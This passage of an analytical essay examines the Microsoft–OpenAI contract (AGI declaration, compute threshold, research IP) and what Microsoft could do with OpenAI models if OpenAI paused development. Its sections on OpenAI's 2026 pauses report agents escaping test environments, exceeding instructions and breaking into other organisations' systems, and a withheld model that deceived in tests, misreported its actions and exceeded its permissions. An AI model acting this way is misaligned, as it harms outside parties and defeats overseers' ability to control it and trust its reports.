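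The process also started with OpenAI. As announced, the panel would verify OpenAI's declaration of AGI, and nothing suggests that Microsoft could ask it to rule without one. OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights alone, but it could still keep the pre-AGI terms in force by not declaring AGI.

### The compute threshold

Under one of those pre-AGI terms, if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before AGI was declared, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds". In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft described these thresholds as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today".

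The threshold was probably a cap, though *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* describes it as a minimum that Microsoft's models must exceed. A minimum could make sense, since it would stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's IP to make cheap copies of current models. But the earlier limit was a cap, according to Goldman and Kahn, and the companies most likely raised it. The words "significantly larger" also make more sense as reassurance that Microsoft would have room to work. A minimum that high would have severely restricted Microsoft, but the companies presented the terms as giving it more freedom.

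It is harder to say what the threshold measured. "The size of systems used to train leading models" could refer to the computers, in which case the limit might be a number of chips or operations per second, or loosely to the total operations (FLOP) in a training run. If the limit applied only to the computers, Microsoft could get around part of it by training for longer, since a six-month run uses twice as many operations as a three-month run on the same machines.

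### How soon a fixed threshold would bind

The companies have published no figure for the threshold, so this example assumes one. It also assumes that the largest training run of October 2025 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the computation used to train leading models grows fourfold every year. Both numbers are close to estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how much computation developers use. The assumed threshold limits total FLOP and was ten times the largest run, or 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The factor of ten is only a guess at what "significantly larger" means.

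The largest run would then use about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in October 2026 and 8 × 10²⁷ a year later, so it would pass the threshold during 2027. If the threshold is *k* times the largest run at the start, and runs grow by a factor of *g* each year, they reach it after *t* years, where *gᵗ* = *k*, so *t* = ln *k* / ln *g*. With *k* = 10 and *g* = 4, *t* is about 1.66 years, which means June 2027. An error in the starting figure of 5 × 10²⁶ would not change the date, because that figure cancels out.

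| Assumed threshold, as a multiple of the largest run in October 2025 | Reached if runs double each year | Reached if runs grow fourfold | Reached if runs grow fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | May 2027 | August 2026 | July 2026 |
| 10 times | February 2029 | June 2027 | April 2027 |
| 30 times | September 2030 | April 2028 | December 2027 |
| 100 times | June 2032 | February 2029 | September 2028 |

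Because growth is exponential, the dates are not very sensitive to the threshold. If growth is fourfold a year, making the threshold ten times higher delays the date by only 20 months. Every date in the table comes before Microsoft's licence ends, so a limit that looked generous in October 2025 could become a serious obstacle before then.

After these dates, Microsoft could still train models up to the threshold, but its competitors could train larger ones. Better methods would make up for some of the difference. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given result every year, after two years a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve what previously took 2 × 10²⁸. But competitors would have better methods too, as well as larger runs.

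Microsoft might also have less room than the threshold suggests if it started from OpenAI's weights. The companies haven't said whether the limit covers all the computation that went into a model or only Microsoft's share. If it covers all of it, and OpenAI had already used 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train the model, Microsoft could add only 3 × 10²⁷ under the assumed threshold of 5 × 10²⁷.

OpenAI would have some control over Microsoft during a pause if the threshold still applied. The threshold lasted until OpenAI declared AGI, so OpenAI could keep Microsoft's use of its IP under the limit by not declaring it. A declaration would remove the limit, but Microsoft would lose its research rights once the panel agreed. Taken literally, the October terms let Microsoft use OpenAI's confidential methods in training runs of any size between declaration and verification. This gap may appear only because the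 summary of the terms is short, and the contract itself may close it.

### Did the AGI clause end in April 2026?

The April 2026 amendment made OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, "as far as I can tell", and noted that The Verge had concluded the same. Foley, writing for Directions on Microsoft (2026), agreed. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) more cautiously called the phrase an "apparent reference" to the clause.

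By then AGI affected several terms of the contract, and the amendment dealt with only some of them in public.

| Term | Effect of AGI under the October 2025 terms | Announced in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive IP rights, and Azure's exclusive right to API products | End at AGI | Ended immediately |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | End when the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030 regardless, up to a cap |
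| Research IP | Ends when the panel verifies AGI, or after 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Compute threshold | Ends when AGI is declared | Not mentioned |
| Safety guardrails | Apply to models made after AGI | Not mentioned |
| Expert panel | Verifies OpenAI's declaration | Not mentioned |

Willison is right about the part of the clause that caused most of the conflict. A declaration of AGI can no longer end Microsoft's exclusivity, which has already ended, or stop OpenAI's payments. But in OpenAI and Microsoft's joint announcement, those words apply only to the payments. They don't show that the panel has been removed or that Microsoft may now use OpenAI's IP in training runs of any size.

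The companies may have dropped the whole arrangement. They wanted to simplify the partnership, and an expert panel is an elaborate way to settle the few questions that were left. In April they also did not repeat their explicit February assurance that the definition and the process were unchanged. But their silence is weak evidence, as it was for the research rights. OpenAI also had good reason to keep the remaining terms, because they protect its secrets and restrict what a competitor can do with its technology.

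The threshold probably survived, though there is little evidence for this. Most likely, the threshold and the declaration process either both survived or both ended. If the companies had abolished the process but kept the threshold, no declaration could ever have lifted it, and Microsoft would have been foolish to agree to that without getting something in return.

### Building without OpenAI's technology

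The October terms applied the threshold only "if Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI", so it didn't cover a model of any size that Microsoft built without that IP. This was true even before the April amendment, and nothing announced since has changed it. Microsoft could also build such a model with partners. Premise 2 therefore holds with no known limit if Microsoft uses none of OpenAI's IP, but in that case its licence gives it no head start.

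In practice, it may be hard to tell whether Microsoft is using OpenAI's IP. It plainly would be if it retrained OpenAI's weights. It might also be if it started from random weights but followed a confidential OpenAI method for keeping a large run stable. Nolan points out that Microsoft could apply what it learned from OpenAI's research to its own AGI models. That is one of the main benefits of the research rights, but it could also make the threshold apply to a model that Microsoft trained entirely by itself.

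Distillation is another doubtful case, because the companies did not say whether a model's outputs count as IP for this purpose. MAI has a policy against distilling other developers' models, which would help Microsoft argue that its own are independent, but would not settle the matter if Microsoft's engineers had learned methods from OpenAI in other ways. Suleyman's team has hired researchers from OpenAI, according to Goldman and Kahn, and Nadella testified that Microsoft had also won the right to place its own employees at OpenAI. If OpenAI objected to a very large MAI model, Microsoft might need records of how the team developed each important method.

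## What a pause at OpenAI stops and what it leaves in Microsoft's hands

Premise 3 is that Microsoft would hold enough after a pause to start from. If OpenAI had paused in late October 2026, Microsoft would almost certainly have kept its right to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, which Microsoft had offered to its own customers since 3 September. Its claim to anything newer would have been much weaker. There are precedents for a pause, since OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times in 2026 and in September shelved a model it had planned to release in October. But all of these stops were partial, and the ones whose length OpenAI has disclosed were short.

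### What OpenAI could stop

OpenAI could stop pretraining new models and carry on with everything else. It could still post-train the base models it already had and release the results, so customers might notice nothing for a year or more. Microsoft would have a right to each new release.

OpenAI could instead stop reinforcement learning on existing models. Developers now use this stage to teach models to work as agents that run code and use tools for long periods. An unsafe model can therefore do damage during reinforcement learning, before anyone outside the company has used it. Pretraining carries less of this risk because the model only predicts text. A company worried about its agents would probably stop reinforcement learning first.

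OpenAI could also finish a model and decide not to release it, or tell its own staff to stop using models with tools. Stopping internal use would slow other work too. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising training. If OpenAI switched off the supervising models, it might have to delay a training run it had not decided to stop.

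The most complete pause would stop all work, including support for partners. OpenAI would deliver no new files, fix no faults and answer no questions from Microsoft's engineers. This would go far beyond anything OpenAI did in 2026.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 pauses mostly followed incidents in which its agents escaped their test environments or went beyond their instructions, sometimes breaking into other organisations' systems.

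The narrowest pause affected a single model. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests, added monitoring that covers a whole task, and then restored access. Only a limited group inside the company had been using the model, so Microsoft's customers had no reason to notice the pause.

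In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed these jobs one by one and let some resume. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

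OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it published that post on 1 September.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model and would slow development until the right safeguards were in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It launched Astra 27 days later. Microsoft began offering the model to a limited group of customers the same day (Sweetman and Moneypenny, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

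If OpenAI had never released Astra, the best model Microsoft could clearly have claimed would probably have been Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's staff had Astra for weeks before the launch. OpenAI reported that on an internal test built from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, Astra produced working attacks far more often than Sol and wrote much less text to do it. The result is OpenAI's own and covers only cybersecurity, but it shows how far the last released model can fall behind the best one within a few months.

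OpenAI said on 25 September that it had stopped training its latest models, its second such halt in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI also stopped evaluating its most capable models and using them internally.

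OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause had lasted "11 days", which would put its start on 20 September, five days before the announcement. NDTV dates the incident behind the pause to 2 September, probably a misprint for the 20th. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, repaired the flaws they found, and cut frontier training off from the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), carrying a Reuters report of 23 October, adds that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses during an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards,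 but they had not verified the fixes. More pauses are likely, since OpenAI expects to have to stop again as new problems appear, according to the Los Angeles Times.

It is unclear whether OpenAI stopped any pretraining in 2026. OpenAI described the August pause as a pause in reinforcement learning. Reports of the September pause refer to "training" in general, but OpenAI's statement about resuming mentions only reinforcement learning and internal use. OpenAI may therefore have kept pretraining its next base model during both pauses.

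Neither training pause seems to have interrupted Microsoft's supply of released models. On 22 September, two days after the September pause apparently began, *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) presented three OpenAI models to companies that build agents on Microsoft's platform. This is good evidence that OpenAI can stop training without cutting off Microsoft, but weak evidence about a pause of a year or more. Microsoft could hardly have organised a large training run of its own within 11 or 14 days, and it had little reason to try while OpenAI intended to resume.

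### What Microsoft would hold after each kind of pause

The certainty column below concerns Microsoft's legal right unless it mentions a copy.

| What OpenAI stops | What Microsoft would hold | Contractual basis | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pretraining only | All released models, including new ones made from existing base models; for a successor not yet begun, methods only | Licence to models and products through 2032; research rights for methods | High for released models; low for methods |
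| Reinforcement learning on existing models | The last released model, and perhaps a half-trained checkpoint | Licence through 2032; weights are outside research IP, but a checkpoint may count as an internal model | High for the released model; low for the checkpoint |
| Release of a finished model | The last released model, and perhaps the withheld one | Licence to "models"; research IP includes models "intended for internal deployment or research only" | High for the released model; moderate for a right to the withheld one; low for a copy of it |
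| Internal use with tools | The same models as before, with later releases probably delayed | Licence through 2032 | High |
| All work, including support for partners | The last version OpenAI delivered, and whatever methods Microsoft's staff had already learned | Licence through 2032; research rights through 2030 at the latest, if they survived April 2026 | High for the right to released models; moderate for a complete working copy; low for methods |

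Microsoft's position is strongest where it needs nothing new from OpenAI. It already runs GPT-6 Astra for customers, so it would not need another model file to keep the service going if OpenAI stopped training. But Astra's safety depends partly on programs outside the model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and also added separate classifiers and monitors that check requests, reasoning and actions. If OpenAI stopped supporting its partners, Microsoft would have to maintain these programs itself. People constantly find new ways around such protections, so those that were adequate on the day of the pause might not be a year later.

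A half-trained checkpoint would be more useful for building a successor, but Microsoft's claim to it is weak. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save during training, partly so that they can restart after a crash. To continue the run exactly, they also need the optimiser's state, which consists of running averages used to decide how far to adjust each weight. A common method keeps two for every weight. For reinforcement learning, they need the practice tasks and graders as well. Microsoft could restart from the weights alone, but it would be doing its own training from OpenAI's halfway point and might not get the result OpenAI was aiming for.

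It is also unclear which class of IP a checkpoint belongs to. A checkpoint is mostly weights, which fall outside research IP, but OpenAI could argue that a half-trained model exists only for research because nobody intends to deploy it.

The August hold may not have left a checkpoint for Microsoft to claim. On 18 August OpenAI described its largest run as "planned", which suggests that it had not started, but two weeks later OpenAI wrote that it had "restarted" the run, which suggests that it was already under way before the hold. If it had never begun, Microsoft could have claimed only the model the run was meant to start from and the methods OpenAI intended to use.

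Axios reported that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. So Microsoft probably can't count on finding the intermediate versions of such a model in its own data centres, even if it later receives the finished one.

If OpenAI paused after designing a successor but before starting to train it, there would be no weights. Microsoft would have whatever it had learned of the design, and would have the right to use it only if its research rights survived the April 2026 amendment. This is the least a pause could leave Microsoft with, and it could easily happen, because a company that thought its next model too dangerous to build would ideally stop before building it.

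### GPT-6.1 Astra, built for release and then withheld

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It had designed the model for ChatGPT and its programming assistant, Codex, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, 24 Chasa's Bulgarian summary of the Wall Street Journal's story, reported that the new model was better than earlier ones at writing and at complex tasks done without human help. But it was more deceptive in tests, did not always report its actions accurately, and exceeded its permissions without checking back.

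OpenAI had probably finished most of the training by then. It said that the September training pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 24 Chasa, and the release was at most about a month away. OpenAI gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. The case is therefore close to the one that matters most for Premise 3, in which OpenAI has a better model than any it has released and withholds it for safety reasons.

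There appears to be no public report that Microsoft received, tested or offered GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither Rai's account nor Mediafax's mentions Microsoft. This is only weak evidence that Microsoft never had the model, because pre-release tests are normally confidential. Microsoft was ready to offer GPT-6 Astra on launch day, and preparing a cloud service for a large model takes time, so its engineers probably had some early access. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra close enough to its planned launch that similar preparations could already have begun.

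Microsoft's right to a model depends first on whether OpenAI "intended" it only for internal use or research, which would make it research IP. The model that played the main part in the July attack is a clear example, since OpenAI never meant to release it, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. GPT-6.1 Astra is different because OpenAI built it for customers. If what counts is OpenAI's intention during development, Astra is not research IP and Microsoft's right to it runs through 2032.

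OpenAI could argue that a model's status depends on what the company now intends to do with it, so GPT-6.1 Astra became a research model on the day OpenAI gave up on releasing it. The company plans to investigate the causes of the model's faults and then use reinforcement learning to reward better behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

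This argument would let OpenAI move any unreleased model into the class with the shorter licence term, and back again, simply by changing its plans. Courts are usually reluctant to read a contract in a way that lets one side defeat the other's rights whenever it likes. Internal use also isn't enough to make a model internal-only, since OpenAI's staff used GPT-6 Astra before its launch and that model was plainly a product. GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore probably not research IP, but "intended" could have either meaning, and the contract may define it.

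Microsoft might still have a claim to the model if it lost this argument. If its rights to research IP survived April 2026, Microsoft could claim GPT-6.1 Astra under either class, and the classification would mainly determine how long its rights lasted. If those rights ended in April, Microsoft could not claim the model at all if it counted as research IP. The April announcement doesn't distinguish released models from unreleased ones, so it doesn't help either side much.

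Microsoft may also be able to get much of the model's value without winning any of this. Engadget reported that OpenAI will use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6. If OpenAI releases one of them, Microsoft will have a clear right to a model built on the same pretraining. Judging by its name, GPT-6 Astra may share that base too, though OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed this. If it does, Microsoft already has the most expensive part of the shelved model in a released one, and mainly lacks the later training, which produced some of the improvements and perhaps some of the faults.

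### What safety guardrails might let OpenAI refuse

OpenAI could accept that Microsoft has a right to GPT-6.1 Astra and still refuse to hand it over by arguing that no adequate guardrails exist. The guardrails condition that OpenAI announced in October 2025 most naturally applies only to models made after AGI, because it appears next to the words about AGI. A broader but less natural reading would apply it to all the models covered by the extension to 2032.

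On the narrower reading, OpenAI could rely on the condition only after AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came close to saying it had when GPT-6 Astra launched. He told reporters that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios. These remarks are probably not the formal declaration that the contract describes, and under the October terms a panel would have to verify one. But OpenAI now has a possible safety reason to declare AGI, because it could then argue that GPT-6.1 Astra is a post-AGI model and that Microsoft may have it only with guardrails.

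If the condition did apply, its effect would depend on what OpenAI could reasonably demand. OpenAI's own protections suggest what those demands might be. For its more capable models, OpenAI requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference computing it covers. OpenAI also isolates risky jobs from the internet and from its other networks.

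Microsoft could meet demands like these with money and engineering time, so they would delay its use of the model and make it more expensive but wouldn't prevent it. OpenAI might even have to share some of its monitoring methods for Microsoft to comply, and those methods could be research IP.

GPT-6.1 Astra's faults give OpenAI a better argument for refusing outright, because they lie in how the model behaves. A monitor can stop some forbidden actions, but it doesn't make a model report honestly on what it has done. OpenAI took this position before it shelved the model, writing that its monitoring safeguards "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase". It could say that the only appropriate guardrail is to retrain the model until it passes the tests, and that it has nothing safe to deliver until then.

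Microsoft could answer that it wanted the model for research and would not offer it to customers. GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet the bar for release, which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described as particularly high when models go to users, according to Rai. OpenAI evidently considers the model safe enough to study in its own lab, and Microsoft could offer to keep it under the same controls. OpenAI might still object, since Jain also said that development must be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it", as quoted by Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. But OpenAI would find it harder to argue that Microsoft could not safely run a model in isolation while OpenAI was doing so itself.

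## How far an existing OpenAI model could be taken without OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI stopped all work, and Microsoft kept the weights and inference code of OpenAI's best released model but received nothing more. In October 2026 that model was GPT-6 Astra. By early December it was GPT-6.2 Astra, which the AI blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model. Microsoft could sell such a model for years and noticeably improve it, though most of the improvement would probably come in the first year. Premise 3 requires this to be a sufficient start. Whether it is depends on how fast other developers advance in the meantime and how much of the work on a successor the model could do itself.

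### Serving the model

Microsoft already serves OpenAI's models to its own customers, so it could almost certainly keep an existing one running. The main requirement is memory. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 671 gigabytes, more than any single AI chip can hold today, so Microsoft would need software that splits a model that size across several chips.

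Microsoft could also get better answers from unchanged weights by using more computation on each answer. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models that do this. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives a rough idea of the gain. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 and its Pro version 155.1. The difference was 2.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. These differences are small, the scores' margins of error overlap, and OpenAI may have changed more than the amount of computation. If the differences are about right, extra computation improves a model by roughly as much as two months of progress at the frontier, but it makes every answer more expensive.

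The model's knowledge would stop where its training data stopped. Microsoft could connect it to a search engine, which works well for news and prices but less well for things like a programming library that has changed so much that the code the model learned to write for it is now wrong.

### Fine-tuning, and the case of MAI-DS-R1

Fine-tuning requires example answers, training code and much more memory than running a model does. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, largely because it stores the optimiser's state as well as the weights. For a model of DeepSeek-R1's size, that comes to almost 11 terabytes. Microsoft has the memory, and the October 2025 terms give it rights to OpenAI's fine-tuning code, but it would have to supply the example answers itself.

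Microsoft has already adapted another company's model. DeepSeek-R1 refused to answer questions on many politically sensitive topics, and in 2025 Microsoft's AI division released a retrained version that answers them. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* model card, the training set consisted of 110,000 safety and non-compliance examples from Tulu 3, a public dataset, and about 350,000 multilingual examples that Microsoft developed on topics with reported biases. DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning and final answers for both sets, according to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* catalogue entry. Microsoft reported that the new model answered 99.3 percent of the questions in its test of blocked topics and reasoned about as well as the original, according to Systems Analysis Wiki's *MAI (Microsoft)* (2026).

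This is good evidence that Microsoft can change the behaviour of another developer's very large mixture-of-experts model without ruining it. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of topics often makes a model worse at other tasks, but R1 kept its reasoning ability, at least in Microsoft's own tests.

But MAI-DS-R1 is weak evidence that Microsoft could make an OpenAI model more capable, because that wasn't Microsoft's goal with R1. Training R1 on its own answers could teach it to state information it had already learned, but would do little to help it solve problems it couldn't solve before. DeepSeek had also published a paper describing how it made R1, whereas OpenAI keeps most of its methods secret. The project therefore supports the claim that Microsoft could adapt an existing model, but provides almost no evidence that it could build a successor.

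### More reinforcement learning on the same base

Most of the remaining improvement would probably come from reinforcement learning, for which Microsoft would need practice tasks, graders, and isolated computers where the model can run code. It would also need some chips to generate the model's attempts at the tasks and others to update its weights.

Microsoft has built much of this for its own models. It used more than 5 million science and mathematics questions and more than 160,000 coding questions in post-training its first reasoning model, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*. Systems Analysis Wiki describes how Microsoft's reinforcement-learning software, Rocket, lets some machines keep updating the weights while others are still working on long tasks. As a result, some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Microsoft would have to adapt this software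 to OpenAI's architecture.

Microsoft also sells a service that trains its models on customers' own workflows. These workflows could be excellent practice tasks because they come from real jobs. However, Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* describes the training environments as "accessible only to" the customer, so Microsoft may not be free to use them to improve a general model.

The best public evidence of how much reinforcement learning can improve a fixed base model comes from DeepSeek, which made several models from the same base. The scores below are from Epoch AI.

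| Model | Released | Index score | What DeepSeek changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | Ordinary post-training |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning |
| DeepSeek-R1, second version | May 2025 | 142.0 | More post-training |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | Further training of the base, then new post-training |

DeepSeek gained 6.6 points by teaching the model to reason at length before answering. The second version of R1 gained only 2.3 more in four months, while the frontier rose by about 5. On this evidence, the gains from a new kind of post-training come early and then level off. (The margins of error for the two versions of R1 overlap, so the second gain could be smaller or larger than it looks.)

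The last row is more encouraging for Microsoft. DeepSeek resumed training its old base on more data, which is much cheaper than starting again, and by December 2025 it was about 8 points behind Epoch's trend for the frontier, the same gap as a year earlier. Evidently a company can go a year without pretraining a new model from scratch and not fall further behind the frontier. But DeepSeek was following others, and copying a step that others have shown to work is easier than finding the next one.

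OpenAI's history suggests that post-training can do even more. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, gives the log-perplexity of its base models, which is their average loss on text they have not seen. The figure is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from 40 to 47 percent.

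In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi concludes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Over those years OpenAI's score on Epoch's index rose by 27 points. It rose by 17.5 points in the 15 months between o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.2. That is about 14 points a year, as fast as the frontier as a whole. If post-training produced nearly all of that gain, a company with a good enough base model could keep up for more than a year without better pretraining.

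This is open to doubt, because OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and code is only part of what a base model learns. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which could distort the comparison, and thezvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Similar losses also don't show that the models share a base, since OpenAI may have trained several new bases in those years, with fresher data or lower running costs.

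Even if thezvi is right, Microsoft should expect less from Astra than OpenAI got from models of GPT-4's quality. In 2023 nobody had yet given those models large-scale training in reasoning, so most of the gain was still available. Astra has already had a great deal of it. OpenAI describes post-training as a way to bring out abilities that pretraining has already created, and on that view each base has a ceiling. (Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and the author of the post, was arguing for common limits on pretraining progress, so he had some reason to stress pretraining.)

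Gains level off partly because of how a common form of reinforcement learning works. The model attempts each task several times, and training favours the better attempts. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the task. For a task that the model solves with probability *p*, the chance of this is *pⁿ* + (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, where *n* is the number of attempts. With 16 attempts, the chance is close to zero if the model solves the task half the time, but 85 percent if it solves the task 1 percent or 99 percent of the time. As the model improves, Microsoft would have to keep finding harder tasks, and hard tasks are often difficult to grade.

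Microsoft could still find gains that OpenAI had missed. GPT-6.2 Astra has "the intelligence", as thezvi puts it, but is worse than earlier models in many practical ways. Willison (2026) quotes a reviewer who asked the model to make a video game level and found it stuck two hours later on a question about its own internal file names. Better post-training might fix faults like these without a new base model. But OpenAI released the model with these faults despite all its methods and staff, so they may not be easy to fix.

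Microsoft would also face the risk behind OpenAI's 2026 pauses, because more reinforcement learning on the same weights could lead to similar escapes from Microsoft's data centres.

### Distilling the model into others

Microsoft could use the model as a teacher to train other models, including its own. It would need a student model, a large set of prompts, enough chips to generate the answers, and permission to use OpenAI's technology in this way. An ordinary customer can train a student only on the teacher's text, but with the weights Microsoft could also record the probability the teacher gave to every other possible token, often more than 100,000 of them. The student then learns which alternatives were nearly as likely, and usually needs fewer examples.

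Distillation mostly makes a model cheaper to run. A student model that only imitates its teacher will rarely be better overall, so distillation would give Microsoft smaller models for Copilot but no successor to the OpenAI model. Microsoft could get somewhat further by first training specialist copies of the model, for example one for mathematics and another for programming, and then distilling them into a single student. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* reports that Microsoft built its own reasoning model this way.

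Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, may show how close distillation can bring a company to the frontier. Senior US officials accused its developer, Moonshot, of training on the outputs of American models. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, about 4 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. But Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation rather than Moonshot's own research.

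To distill an OpenAI model, Microsoft would first have to make an exception to its policy against distilling other developers' models. It defends that policy by arguing that a distilled model inherits traits from the model it was trained on. The contractual limits on building with OpenAI's technology might also apply to the distilled model.

### How fast a frozen model falls behind

A licence gives Microsoft what OpenAI has already made. The main reason to doubt that Microsoft could continue OpenAI's work just by holding OpenAI's best model is that other developers would keep improving theirs. The best model in the world on the day of a pause would be an ordinary one a year or two later.

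The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is roughly the gap between GPT-5.2, which scored 153.3, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 when OpenAI released it in September 2026. The table assumes that Microsoft starts with a model that matches the best score. If competitors then gain *r* points a year and Microsoft adds a total of *p* points by post-training, Microsoft is *rt* − *p* points behind after *t* years. The table sets *p* at 3 after six months, 5 after a year and 6 after two years. These values are guesses, based loosely on how DeepSeek's gains tailed off.

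| Time since the pause | Competitors gain 14 points a year, model unchanged | Competitors gain 14 points a year, Microsoft improves the model | Competitors slow to 6 points a year, model unchanged | Competitors stop too, model unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 points behind | 4 behind | 3 behind | Level |
| 12 months | 14 behind | 9 behind | 6 behind | Level |
| 24 months | 28 behind | 22 behind | 12 behind | Level |

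At 15 points a year, the unchanged model would be 7.5 points behind after six months, 15 after a year and 30 after two years. The slower rate of 6 points a year is Epoch's figure for models without reasoning training, which led the field before September 2024.

After six months, an unchanged Astra would be seven points behind the best models. That is slightly more than the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, and many customers would hardly notice the difference or would accept it for a lower price. After two years, Astra would compare with the best models about as DeepSeek-R1 compares with Astra now, and few people would choose it for difficult work. If the guesses in the table are right, Microsoft's own improvements would delay that decline by about five months.

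GPT-5.2 has already fallen behind in this way. It ranked second of 151 models when OpenAI released it in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* now ranks it 44th of 242. It scores 155 points, against 173 for the best model. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, it solves 32 percent of the problems, while the best model solves all of them. The 18-point gap appears to have opened faster than the long-run trend, although small differences between Epoch's pages mean little because it re-estimates old scores as it adds data. GPT-6 Astra, at 167 points, is also already well behind the best model.

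A leading model usually loses first place much sooner. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

The frozen weights would also become easier to replace. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If that continued, a competitor could match the frozen model after two years with about a thirty-sixth of the computation. So Microsoft's special access would be worth most in the first months after a pause, when competitors could match the model only at great expense.

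But if competitors paused as well as OpenAI, an unchanged OpenAI model would stay level with the frontier for as long as the pause lasted, and Microsoft could take the lead with even modest post-training. By the guesses above, Microsoft would be 5 points ahead after a year. An unchanged model would therefore do little to keep Microsoft at the frontier if OpenAI paused alone, but it could seriously undermine an industry-wide pause that Microsoft didn't join.

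### Could the model do the research itself?

The best reply to the ageing argument is that Microsoft could improve the model. A model that can write code, run experiments and interpret the results can help build its successor. Microsoft could run as many copies as its chips allowed, without paying OpenAI's prices or following its usage limits. If those copies could do most of what OpenAI's researchers do, the licence would give Microsoft something close to a research laboratory.

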